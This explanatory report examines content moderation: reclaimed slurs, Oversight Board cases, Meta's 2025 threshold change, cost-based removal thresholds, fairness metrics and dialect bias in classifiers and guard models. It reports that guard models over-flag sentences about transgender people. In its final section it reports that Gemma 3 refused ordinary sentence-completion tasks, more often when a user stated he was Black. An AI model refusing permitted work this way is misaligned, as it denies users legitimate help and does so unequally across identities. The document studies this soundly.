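The results also fit poorly with the distinction between pride and closeness. If outsiders may use a word reclaimed in pride but not one reclaimed for closeness, the speaker should matter more for closeness, but in the study the speaker mattered more for pride. When labelers saw the f-word as reclaimed in pride, their decisions depended on the speaker 42 percentage points more often than when they saw no reclamation. For closeness, the increase was 19 points. The increase was also larger for pride with the other two words. However, Chance and colleagues think there is too little data for firm statistical conclusions, and the labelers barely agreed on which kind of reclamation a post contained.

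The interviews give one reason for the disagreement. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men who are not trans, and felt like an outsider to it. A system that recorded their identity only as "LGBTQIA+" would count them as an insider. Other interviewees said their views changed as they moved between countries and communities or learned more about a word's history.

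Chance and colleagues then compared Perspective's "identity attack" score with the share of labelers who would report each post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when labelers imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider, which suggests that Perspective in effect scores posts as if outsiders wrote them. No post with the n-word scored below 0.40. The small gap for outsiders is weaker evidence of good judgment than it appears, because labelers split almost evenly on those posts and a middling score for every post would also have produced a fairly small gap. For the f-word, the two gaps were nearly equal (0.31 and 0.30). For the b-word, the score was slightly closer to labelers' judgments when they imagined a woman as the author.

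### Meta's exception for reclaimed slurs

Meta bans slurs on Facebook and Instagram but allows them "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear. The exception does not require Meta to know who is speaking. In the Oversight Board's *South Africa slurs* decision, about a Facebook post from May 2021, Meta said it should not "guess, decide, or gather data about users' membership" in a protected group. Chance and colleagues also oppose predicting authors' identities, because doing so would support surveillance.

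The user in the South African case had a profile picture of a Black person and criticized Black people who thought that living among white people raised their status. The post addressed such readers with two racial slurs, one of them the n-word. The Board upheld the removal. It based its decision mainly on the other slur, which Facebook said Black South Africans had never reclaimed, and noted that the user had written "you" and not "we". A few members thought that the exception should have applied because the user was criticizing privileged members of the group. The Board had the profile, the full post and expert advice, but its members still disagreed about what the user's apparent identity implied.

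Because the exception depends on clear intent, it should suit public statements of pride better than affectionate use between friends. An activist can explain in a caption why they are reclaiming a word, but friends rarely explain how they greet each other. Yet Meta has also removed posts from users who did explain their intent. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerned an Instagram account about queer Arab culture, which posted pictures of words that people use against men they consider effeminate. In the caption, the user wrote in Arabic and English that they did not condone using the words as insults and wanted to reclaim their power.

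Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up and the second removed it. The third restored it on appeal, the fourth removed it after a new report, and the fifth upheld that removal. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice it and asked for another review. The company could not explain the three wrong decisions because it did not require moderators to record their reasons. Knowing more about the speaker would probably not have helped, because the caption already contained what the moderators needed.

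Two later Oversight Board cases follow the same pattern. *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (April 2025) concerns a drag performer's caption that Meta removed because it used a form of the f-slur, to refer only to the performer. *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (April 2026) concerns a picture that Meta removed although it contained no slur. Two other pictures in the same post contained a reclaimed one.

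The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (June 2026) covers five more removals in five countries. A drag queen in Greece and a Turkish speaker in Berlin used words equivalent to the f-word about themselves. A video from India about a 19th-century revolutionary used a caste name that Dalit communities, which the caste system marginalizes, have reclaimed. In the United States, a white rapper in a rap battle responded to a Black rapper's use of the n-word with a slur for white people.

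The fifth post is closest to the greeting in the group chat. A Facebook user in Ecuador had called a friend by a word that people once used to demean Indigenous and mixed-race people, and told the Board that it was "a simple greeting of affection". The user did not state their background in the comment. Meta restored the comment because Ecuadorians often use the word as an endearment, so it could decide the case from local usage without knowing the speaker's ancestry.

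Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) acknowledges that all five removals were mistakes. These cases cannot show how often the exception fails, because the Board chose them from appeals and Meta had already conceded the errors. In September 2024, the Board asked Meta to publish the results of its hate speech accuracy audits in a form comparable across languages. Meta had not shared the data by June 2026.

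## The view that some wrong removals are an acceptable price

A platform could stop removing friendly uses of slurs by allowing every slur, but it would also leave up the abuse. Some platforms, researchers and anti-hate groups therefore accept that any system strict enough to catch serious harm will remove some harmless posts. The hate that classifiers miss also harms minorities, often the same ones whose posts they wrongly flag.

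Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a dilemma in which narrow enforcement misses harmful posts and broad enforcement makes too many mistakes. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026), a study of posts that mix English with another language, treats letting hate through as the more serious error. Its system is allowed to pass at most 5% of hateful posts but to flag up to 10% of harmless ones, and within those limits it sends as few posts as possible to human reviewers. If 1% of a million posts were hateful, a system at both limits would miss 500 of them and wrongly flag 99,000 harmless posts.

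The main argument for strictness is how much hate platforms miss. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets, and violent hate no more often than the rest.

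Classifiers alone could not have fixed this. At every threshold, the best model for each language either missed much of the hate or flagged many tweets that were not hateful. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught most of the hate only by wrongly flagging a great many tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, deleting those would have removed roughly 21 non-hateful tweets for every hateful one.

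### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose a post has probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a wrong removal and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected costs are:

- removing the post: (1 − p) × C_FP
- leaving it up: p × C_FN

Removal is the better choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

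If a miss is four times as bad as a wrong removal, the threshold for removing a post is a 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 chance that it is harmful. Take 100 posts that each have a 25% chance of being harmful. Removing them all causes 75 wrong removals, while leaving them up causes 25 misses, which are as bad as 100 wrong removals. The platform should therefore remove them, even though three in four are harmless.

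Elkan (2001) derived a more general version of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In one of his examples, a bank refuses a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost the bank far more than annoying a customer would.

Two people can therefore agree on how likely a post is to be harmful and still disagree about removing it. The probability of harm above which a post should be removed is 0.5 if a wrong removal and a miss are considered equally bad, and 0.8 if a wrong removal is considered four times as bad. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) mainly treats a miss as five times as bad as a wrong removal, which gives a threshold of 0.167, but also tests other ratios and describes the weighting as a contested value choice.

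The threshold also depends on what the platform does to the post. Wrongly hiding a post behind a warning usually hurts its author less than wrongly deleting it. If hiding does a quarter of the damage and prevents just as much harm, the threshold drops from 0.2 to about 0.06.

Affordable human review, by contrast, raises the threshold for automatic removal. Yadav's main example penalizes a review half as much as a wrong removal and a miss five times as much, and it assumes that the reviewer decides correctly. Under those assumptions, the platform should leave up posts scoring below 0.1, remove those above 0.5 and send the rest to a reviewer. Without review, the threshold for removal would be 0.167, so a platform that defends a low threshold is partly defending its decision not to hire more reviewers.

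Tonneau and colleagues estimate that hiring enough human reviewers is affordable. In their simulation, software ranks tweets by how hateful they seem and how much attention they are getting, and people decide what to remove. Preventing 80% of exposure to English-language hate this way would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They argue that moderation without human review leaves more hate online and removes more legitimate speech.

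A platform has to choose which posts its reviewers see. Yadav tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 online comments and found almost no relation between how unsure the model was about a comment and how much people disagreed about it. The model was often confident about sarcastic or coded remarks that people disagreed about. If it treats reclaimed slurs the same way, a platform that sends reviewers only the posts the model is unsure about would miss many of them.

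### When the score is not a probability

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the posts scored 0.2 are harmful, and many scores are not. In Yadav's audit, when the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of its raters had called it toxic.

A score can also be right for the training data and wrong for the platform. Elkan shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless posts gives a post a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On a platform where 1% of posts are harmful, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so the post's odds become 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. That is well below 0.2, and the platform should leave the post up. (The correction assumes that harmful posts look the same in both places, and harmless posts too.)

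Errors that affect one community are harder to correct. Suppose a platform treats missing a harmful post as four times as bad as removing a harmless one, and so removes any post that scores above 0.2. A classifier gives a post in African American English a score of 0.3, but only 10% of posts in that dialect with that score are harmful. The platform removes the post, even though removal has an expected harm of 0.9, compared with 0.4 for leaving it up. The rule can justify wrong removals that result from real uncertainty, but not those that result from biased labels or a learned shortcut.

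The costs affect which classifier a platform should buy as well as where it sets the threshold. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as moderators, compares them by this formula:

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × false-negative rate

Here π is the base rate of harmful content and λ is how heavily a miss is weighted relative to a wrong flag. No model had the lowest weighted error in every setting. One did best when at most 5% of the content was harmful, and another only when harmful content was common and misses were weighted heavily.

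In the 2024 tests by Hartmann and colleagues, Amazon missed fewer toxic comments than Perspective but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Under the formula, Amazon is the better choice when half the comments are toxic, as in the test, even if a miss is only a third as bad as a wrong flag. If 1% are toxic and the error rates stay the same, a miss has to be about 32 times as bad as a wrong flag before Amazon is better.

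### Hate in a familiar format

In September 2020, an Instagram user posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, with a speech bubble titled "Fun Facts About The Holocaust". Gizmodo noted that the post appeared to copy a popular meme template, "Fun Facts With Squidward". The text questioned whether the Nazis could have murdered six million Jews and whether there had been crematoria at Auschwitz.

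According to the Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024), users reported the post six times for hate speech. Automated systems handled four of the reports, and either classified the post as acceptable or closed the report under a policy Meta introduced early in the pandemic to reduce reviewers' workload. Human reviewers considered the other two and left the post up both times. When a user appealed in May 2023, Meta's systems closed the appeal under the same policy. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case.

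The American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group, told the Board that Meta's ban on Holocaust denial was "fully consistent with international human rights standards" (Jewish Insider, 2024), and the Board agreed. An assessment the Board commissioned also found people using the Squidward format to spread other antisemitic claims.

The case shows that both software and people can miss Holocaust denial in a cartoon. It is weaker evidence for stricter classifiers, because four of the six reports came before October 2020, when Meta first banned Holocaust denial, and a person cleared the post again after the ban. Meta could not easily have measured how often this happened, because its reviewers recorded Holocaust denial only as "hate speech". The Board told Meta to measure the accuracy of its enforcement against Holocaust denial specifically.

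The user's intention was also open to dispute. The user told the Board that they were a comedian parodying the alt-right, but in replies under the post they had called the claims "real history".

Pepe the Frog is a harder case, because his ordinary uses far outnumber his hateful ones. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, includes him in its database of hate symbols because alt-right activists adopted racist and antisemitic versions as in-jokes and as a way to harass people. But the ADL's *Pepe the Frog* entry states that most uses "have been, and continue to be, non-bigoted", and that posting a Pepe meme does not make someone a racist. Prospect magazine objected that if context decides what an image means, a list of images adds little.

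When most uses of a meme are harmless, whether a classifier should remove it depends on how large that majority is. Suppose a system can recognize Pepe but nothing else in the picture. If 30% of the Pepe images on a forum were hateful, a removal threshold of 0.2 would justify removing all of them, including the 70% that were harmless. If 2% were hateful, the system should leave them all up unless a miss was more than 49 times as harmful as a wrong removal. A system that could also recognize a Nazi uniform could often distinguish hateful Pepe images from harmless ones instead of treating them all the same.

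The ADL built an image-recognition tool, HateVision, and used it to scan about 152 million profile pictures from Steam, a video game store with its own social network. According to the ADL's report *Steam-Powered Hate*, Pepe accounted for 544,267 of the 996,808 symbols the tool detected, six times as many as the swastika. The report's examples include Pepe in an SS uniform outside Auschwitz. The ADL criticized Valve, which owns Steam, for not dealing with such content systematically.

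In Techdirt's *The ADL's Misguided Attack On Steam*, the law student Elizabeth Grossman replied that the ADL had counted harmless gaming Pepes as hate. The ADL had tried to prevent this by tuning HateVision to make few false detections, even if that meant missing extremist images, so in its own research it did not accept wrong flags for the sake of catching more hate. A reader's comment under the article quotes the ADL's methodology as reporting 97.1% precision on test images. That figure covers all the symbols together, and precision on Steam would be lower if harmless look-alikes were more common there than in the test.

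### Messages that adults consider harmless

Adults who label data can miss harmful messages as well as flag harmless ones. For *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 66 Chinese people aged 13 to 21 and collected 5,092 messages that these participants found toxic but adults did not. The participants supplied 1,794 of the messages from their own time online, and three adult researchers confirmed that they saw nothing toxic in those. The rest came from public datasets. Each participant was assigned 300 texts that adults had marked harmless, and overall the participants flagged about one in six as toxic.

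The participants rated 60% of these missed messages as low risk, meaning they might cause discomfort but probably no emotional or physical harm, and 7% as high risk. If the ratings are right, the harm from a miss varies greatly even among messages that adults overlook, and a single threshold for all of them would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Perspective agreed with the participants' judgments of messages 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did so 61% of the time. GPT-4o missed veiled criticism, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not". It also wrongly flagged jokes and venting, such as "Great, been crawling around in the shadows for a long time". Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of the criticism but also flag more of the jokes.

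The participants were also more tolerant of friends and relatives than of strangers. But when they found a relative's message toxic, they tended to rate it as riskier. Only five participants were under 16, so the results are weak evidence about younger teenagers.

### Who sets the price and who pays it

Adding up the harm from errors across a whole platform can hide how it is divided among communities. In the earlier invented example of a platform with a million posts, one community writes a tenth of them, and the classifier wrongly flags 4% of its harmless posts and 2% of everyone else's. Suppose the platform removes everything the classifier flags, and a miss does as much harm as four wrong removals. The last three columns of the table measure harm in units of one wrong removal.

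| Posts written by | Harmful posts caught | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The community | 900 | 3,600 | 3,960 | −360 |
| Everyone else | 8,100 | 32,400 | 17,820 | +14,580 |
| All users | 9,000 | 36,000 | 21,780 | +14,220 |

The classifier looks well worth running overall, but it does more harm than good on the community's own posts. Defenders can reply that members also benefit when the platform removes outsiders' abuse, and may benefit on balance if they are frequent targets. But the platform could keep that benefit and reduce the harm by correcting the scores of the community's posts.

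Wrong removals and missed abuse harm the same group in some cases and different groups in others. Gay users suffer from both errors when a classifier handles the f-slur badly. With Pepe, a classifier that is too strict removes the posts of people sharing ordinary frog memes, while one that is too lax exposes Jews and other targets of the alt-right to more abuse.

Platforms rarely publish how they weigh missed hate against wrong removals, and outside pressure can change the weight of just one of these errors. Tonneau and colleagues want regulators to make companies pay for the harm caused by the hate they miss. They point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue. But if a company can be fined for missing hate and faces no matching penalty for wrong removals, it has a reason to lower its threshold for removing posts, even if the people who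 lose their posts would have chosen otherwise. Tonneau and colleagues suggest that platforms could reduce a post's visibility instead of deleting it.

Elkan's paper warns that people often measure losses from different starting points, especially when one of the losses is a missed opportunity. A platform makes this mistake if it counts the distress caused by a missed attack but counts no loss from a wrongly deleted joke because the joke is absent.

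### Meta's change of course in 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta decided to accept missing more harmful posts in exchange for fewer wrong removals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", as Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* recounts. Automated systems would continue to look for illegal and severe violations, but Meta would rely more on user reports for less severe ones.

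Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024. It estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large-scale spam attacks. In early 2025 it switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required more than one review before removal. It kept stricter rules for teenagers and continued to hide bullying from them before anyone reported it.

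The table shows Meta's later figures on mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which is Meta's estimate of the share of content views that are of material breaking its rule on such content.

| Period | Wrong removals | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
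| Third quarter of 2025 | under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the US fell by more than 75% in total. Part of the fall is probably due to less enforcement rather than better judgment. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, total removals fell by as much as half in early 2025, and halving removals would halve the mistakes even if the classifiers had not improved.

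Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global figures, reporting that fewer than one in 1,000 posts were wrongly removed. This looks much smaller than one in ten removals because it counts the same mistakes as a share of all posts. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta's estimate of the prevalence of violent content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, but the change in enforcement may explain only part of this. Meta attributed the first rise partly to its effort to reduce mistakes and partly to more people sharing such content. It attributed the third-quarter 2025 rise largely to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the 2026 rise to real-world events. Meta also planned to start using AI to help measure prevalence in 2026, so the estimates may not be comparable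 over time.

Other categories changed less. Bullying on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, after the company used language models to find posts it had been missing. Overall precision on Facebook was still about 91%, so Meta may have caught more violating posts without wrongly removing many more harmless ones.

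The figures are least informative about hate speech, because Meta loosened its hate speech rules in the same announcement. A post that the old rules banned and the new ones allow no longer counts as hate speech, so measured prevalence could fall while people saw more abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated systems had made many mistakes, and noted reports that some LGBTQ+ content had been wrongly suppressed. But it condemned the new rules for allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Meta's headline precision figures cover each platform as a whole, so they do not show whether LGBTQ+ users now lose fewer harmless posts.

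## Are the measured gaps between communities errors?

Even if Meta published its precision figures for each community, they would not be enough to show whether its classifiers treat LGBTQ+ users fairly. A classifier may flag one community's posts more often because it wrongly flags harmless ones, because members post more material that breaks the rules, or because the people who labeled the test data marked posts as harmful that members consider ordinary.

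Each explanation can be tested with different evidence. If researchers write the same message in two dialects and the scores differ, differences in content cannot be the cause. If posts from two communities get the same score but one community's posts are harmful less often, the classifier overstates the risk for that community. If the gap changes when community members relabel the posts, it depended partly on who labeled them.

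Chance also produces gaps. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a classifier with the same 10% error rate for every group. With ten groups and 100 test posts from each, the highest and lowest measured error rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average, and with 400 posts from each, by 4.6 points. Researchers need about 200 posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate 10 points higher than the others, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

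### How different base rates produce a gap

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the false-positive rate (FPR) to the base rate (p), the precision (PPV) and the false-negative rate (FNR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting flagged posts. The classifier correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of all posts, and for each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of all posts. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of posts that are harmless, gives the false-positive rate.

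Suppose two communities write 10,000 posts each and differ only in their base rates of harmful posts. In both communities, a classifier has a precision of 80% and misses 10% of harmful posts.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful posts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 900 | 1,800 |
| Wrong flags | 225 | 450 |
| Harmless posts | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| False-positive rate | 2.5% | 5.6% |

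A flag is equally reliable in both communities, but the classifier is more than twice as likely to flag a harmless post from community B. The platform could require a false-positive rate of 2.5% for both. With the same miss rate, the classifier would wrongly flag only 200 posts in community B, and its precision there would rise to 90%, compared with 80% in community A. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same precision, false-positive rate and miss rate in both groups.

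Chouldechova wrote about a dispute over COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct, which was possible because the recorded rates of reoffending differed: 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

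### Which measure should be equal

The choice of measure depends partly on what happens after a post is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-positive rates matter most when an error means detaining someone, while equal miss rates may matter more when a test only triggers a second look. By the same reasoning, equal false-positive rates would matter more when flagged posts are deleted automatically than when they are sent to a reviewer. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

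A community's false-positive rate depends on how many obviously harmless posts its members write, which is a practical problem when comparing communities. If members of community B also posted 8,000 "good morning" messages that the classifier never flagged, their false-positive rate would fall from 5.6% to 2.8%, even though the classifier would treat their slang and jokes exactly as before.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues used an alternative at Facebook, described in *Fairness On The Ground* (2021). Among posts that score right at the threshold, they compare the share that is harmful in each community. If that share is 20% in one community and 10% in another, the platform is removing posts from the second community on weaker grounds. Extra "good morning" messages do not affect this comparison, because they score far below the threshold.

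Bakalar and colleagues also separate the fairness of a rule from the fairness of its enforcement. A platform could enforce a ban on every use of the n-word with equal accuracy for everyone, but it would still mostly affect people who have reclaimed the word. Error rates would not show this, because every removal would count as correct.

### When the base rate is in dispute

Both the comparison at the threshold and the base rate depend on correct labels. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, the crowd had labeled at least 88% of the African American English (AAE) test tweets offensive. At that base rate, a classifier that caught every tweet labeled offensive and had 94% precision would still have a false-positive rate of about 47%, close to the 46.3% they found. But this is a defense of the classifier only if the crowd labeled the tweets correctly.

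Suppose members of community B review the 2,000 posts that outsiders labeled harmful and decide that half are harmless. Suppose also that the classifier had flagged 90% of each half.

| Community B | Outsiders' labels | Members' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 450 | 1,350 |
| Precision | 80% | 40% |
| False-positive rate | 5.6% | 15% |

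The classifier, the posts and the flags are the same under both sets of labels. The difference in base rates explains the whole gap between the communities under the outsiders' labels. Under the members' labels, the base rates are equal, but community B's false-positive rate is six times as high as community A's. A platform that used the outsiders' labels to show that the gap was not an error would be assuming what it needed to prove.

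Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, studied this kind of problem in the COMPAS data, which record arrests instead of offenses. They supposed that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which would make the true reoffending rates of Black and white defendants equal. Under most assumptions about which defendants had escaped arrest, the gaps in error rates grew, although they should have disappeared if the recorded base rates had caused them. Label errors can also distort measurements for small groups more than for large ones. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that the same level of label error changed one measure of accuracy 1.5 times as much for the minority group.

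New labels from a community's own members would not always make a classifier look worse. In the study by Dorn, Chance and colleagues, AAE speakers marked more anger in AAE tweets than outsiders did. Native speakers may also disagree with a test's official labels. Sabadin and colleagues used posts officially labeled harmless in HateCheck and its multilingual version, but French annotators had labeled 55% of the French posts hateful. A classifier that flagged those French posts would often have agreed with the annotators.

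### The gap at different thresholds

The size of a gap also depends on the threshold. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran toxic-bert, an open toxicity classifier, on 20,000 tweets. The 2016 dialect model had rated half of them very likely AAE and half very likely white-aligned English, which Ghimire treats as standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for standard English. For "identity hate", one of the classifier's narrower categories, the averages were 0.046 and 0.005.

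Ghimire reports that toxic-bert flagged AAE more often at every threshold except the extremes, and shows the gap in a graph without giving figures, but its average size can be calculated from the scores. If a tweet scores 0.3, the classifier flags it at every threshold below 0.3, which is 30% of the range from 0 to 1. The average score of a group of tweets therefore equals the share flagged, averaged over all thresholds. For toxicity, that average is 27.9% for AAE and 14.8% for standard English, a gap of about 13 points. The classifier flags nearly everything at a threshold of 0 and nothing at 1, so the gap must be wider than 13 points somewhere in between.

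How large the gap looks also depends on the category. For identity hate, the average gap is only 4 points, but the AAE rate is almost nine times as high. Critics and defenders could each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

Ghimire concludes that toxic-bert is biased and that no threshold would be fair. But the analysis assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless, so it counts every flag as a false positive, and Ghimire acknowledges that some tweets may be toxic. An unbiased score can also produce a gap at every threshold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulated two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a score that meant the same thing in both. The group with the higher base rate had the higher false-positive rate at every shared threshold.

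A pair of nearly identical sentences is better evidence of bias. Toxic-bert gave "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" a score of 0.68, and 0.90 when "Muslim" replaced "Christian". A threshold of 0.6 flags both sentences, 0.7 flags only the one about the Muslim man, and 0.95 flags neither. The scores are biased whatever the threshold, but of these three, only 0.7 leads to different decisions for the two sentences.

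### Keeping the content the same

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, applied the paired approach to filters that check prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful standard English prompts in five other varieties of English. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that two of the filters flagged.

| Variety of English | NSFW-T | LatentGuard |
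|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Both filters flagged AAE about twice as often as standard English. A different base rate cannot explain this, because every prompt started out harmless. But neither filter flagged all five varieties more often than standard English. NSFW-T flagged Jamaican English half as often as standard English, while LatentGuard flagged it more often. A third filter, OpenAI's moderation model, flagged at most 0.3% of the harmless prompts in any variety.

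Kim and colleagues also tested whether NSFW-T flags text just because it is unusual. They added random typos to the standard prompts until these differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by the CLIP model. The typos barely changed how often NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts, so unfamiliar spelling alone does not explain the gap for AAE.

The main weakness is that no native speaker checked the rewritten prompts, and some of the rewriting added content. In one example, "unmade bed" became "unmade bed all messed up", and NSFW-T's score for the whole prompt rose from 0.07 to 0.69. The CLIP similarity between the harmless Chicano English prompts and their originals was only 0.61, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.56 for two different standard English prompts on the same kind of subject. Chicano English also had the largest gap, so changes in meaning may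 have contributed to it. However, when Kim and colleagues had another model translate the prompts back into standard English, the meaning and toxicity scores hardly differed from the originals.

OpenAI's model had a low false-positive rate, but it missed most of the harmful prompts, catching 30.0% of those in standard English and 26.9% of those in AAE. Rewriting a prompt in AAE therefore made OpenAI's model slightly more lenient, but made the other two filters stricter.

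### An audit of training-data filters and guard models

Matched prompts keep the content fixed, but researchers have to write them. In June 2026, Stranisci and colleagues instead used real sentences from the web to compare four filters for training data and three guard models. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mention, with the four filters listed first. Sentences that Qwen3Guard labeled "controversial" count as flagged.

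| System | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| HateBase list | 3.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 20.5% | 23.0% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

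All three guard models and the Shutterstock list flagged sentences about transgender people roughly one and a half times as often or more. HateBase clearly flagged them less often, and Dolma and HateBERT showed little difference. Stranisci and colleagues describe the guard models as uniformly stricter about everyone except men, but in their own figures Llama Guard 3 flagged 18.9% of sentences about non-binary people and MD-Judge flagged 23.8%, both below the rates for men.

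These sentences mention the groups, but group members did not necessarily write them, so the audit is evidence of how systems react to a subject, not how they treat a dialect or a reclaimed slur. The sentences about each group also differ in content. The Shutterstock list consists of sexual vocabulary, and its verdicts often matched those of MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. If web pages mention transgender people more often in sexual contexts, a guard model that flagged all sexual content equally would still produce a gap. The audit does not compare sentences with similar vocabulary, so it cannot distinguish this effect from a reaction to the identity terms.

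It is also unclear which sentences the rates describe. According to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for each group would have to add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender people they add up to 77%.

The most extreme figures concern Central America. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mention the region, Qwen3Guard 98.7%, Llama Guard 3 95.9% and MD-Judge 65.9%. Llama Guard 3 flagged only 26.2% of sentences about other regions. But Dolma flagged 8.1% of the sentences that mention Central America, and HateBERT 0.4%.

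Stranisci and colleagues do not say how many Central American sentences they had, only that each region in the analysis had at least 50. HateBase's rate of 0.2% implies at least 400, since one flagged sentence in a smaller sample would round to 0.3% or more. A bigger concern than sample size is that many of the sentences could come from a few websites. Sexual vocabulary in 99% of sentences would be odd for ordinary writing about Guatemala or Panama, but not for repeated adult advertising. Until someone checks the sources, these figures are weak evidence that guard models flag text because it mentions Central America.

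Human judgments could show whether the extra flags were wrong. The two linguistics students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 91.3% of what the guard models flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the error rate for all flagged text. It also combines all the groups, so it does not show whether flags on sentences about transgender people were wrong more often than flags on other sentences.

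The students also had a different task from the guard models. They weighed the harm of keeping a sentence in training data against the harm of removing it. One student worried that removing an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, which all three guard models had flagged, could leave sex workers unrepresented. The objectification of sex workers in another advertisement, for webcam performers, counted as a reason to remove it. A platform that bans sexual advertising would presumably consider both flags correct.

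### Dialect and stated identity in AI assistants

Toxicity classifiers have often flagged AAE more than standard English, but the evidence for AI assistants is different. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete about 2,200 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. One began "Criticism of anarchism mainly focuses on claims of". They varied only the instruction. In some versions the user stated his race or nationality, as in "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and in others he wrote in AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, without stating an identity.

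Qwen never refused. Gemma refused as follows:

| Instruction | Share refused |
|---|---|
| User says he is Black | 28.9% |
| User says he is white | 20.7% |
| User says he is Singaporean | 18.8% |
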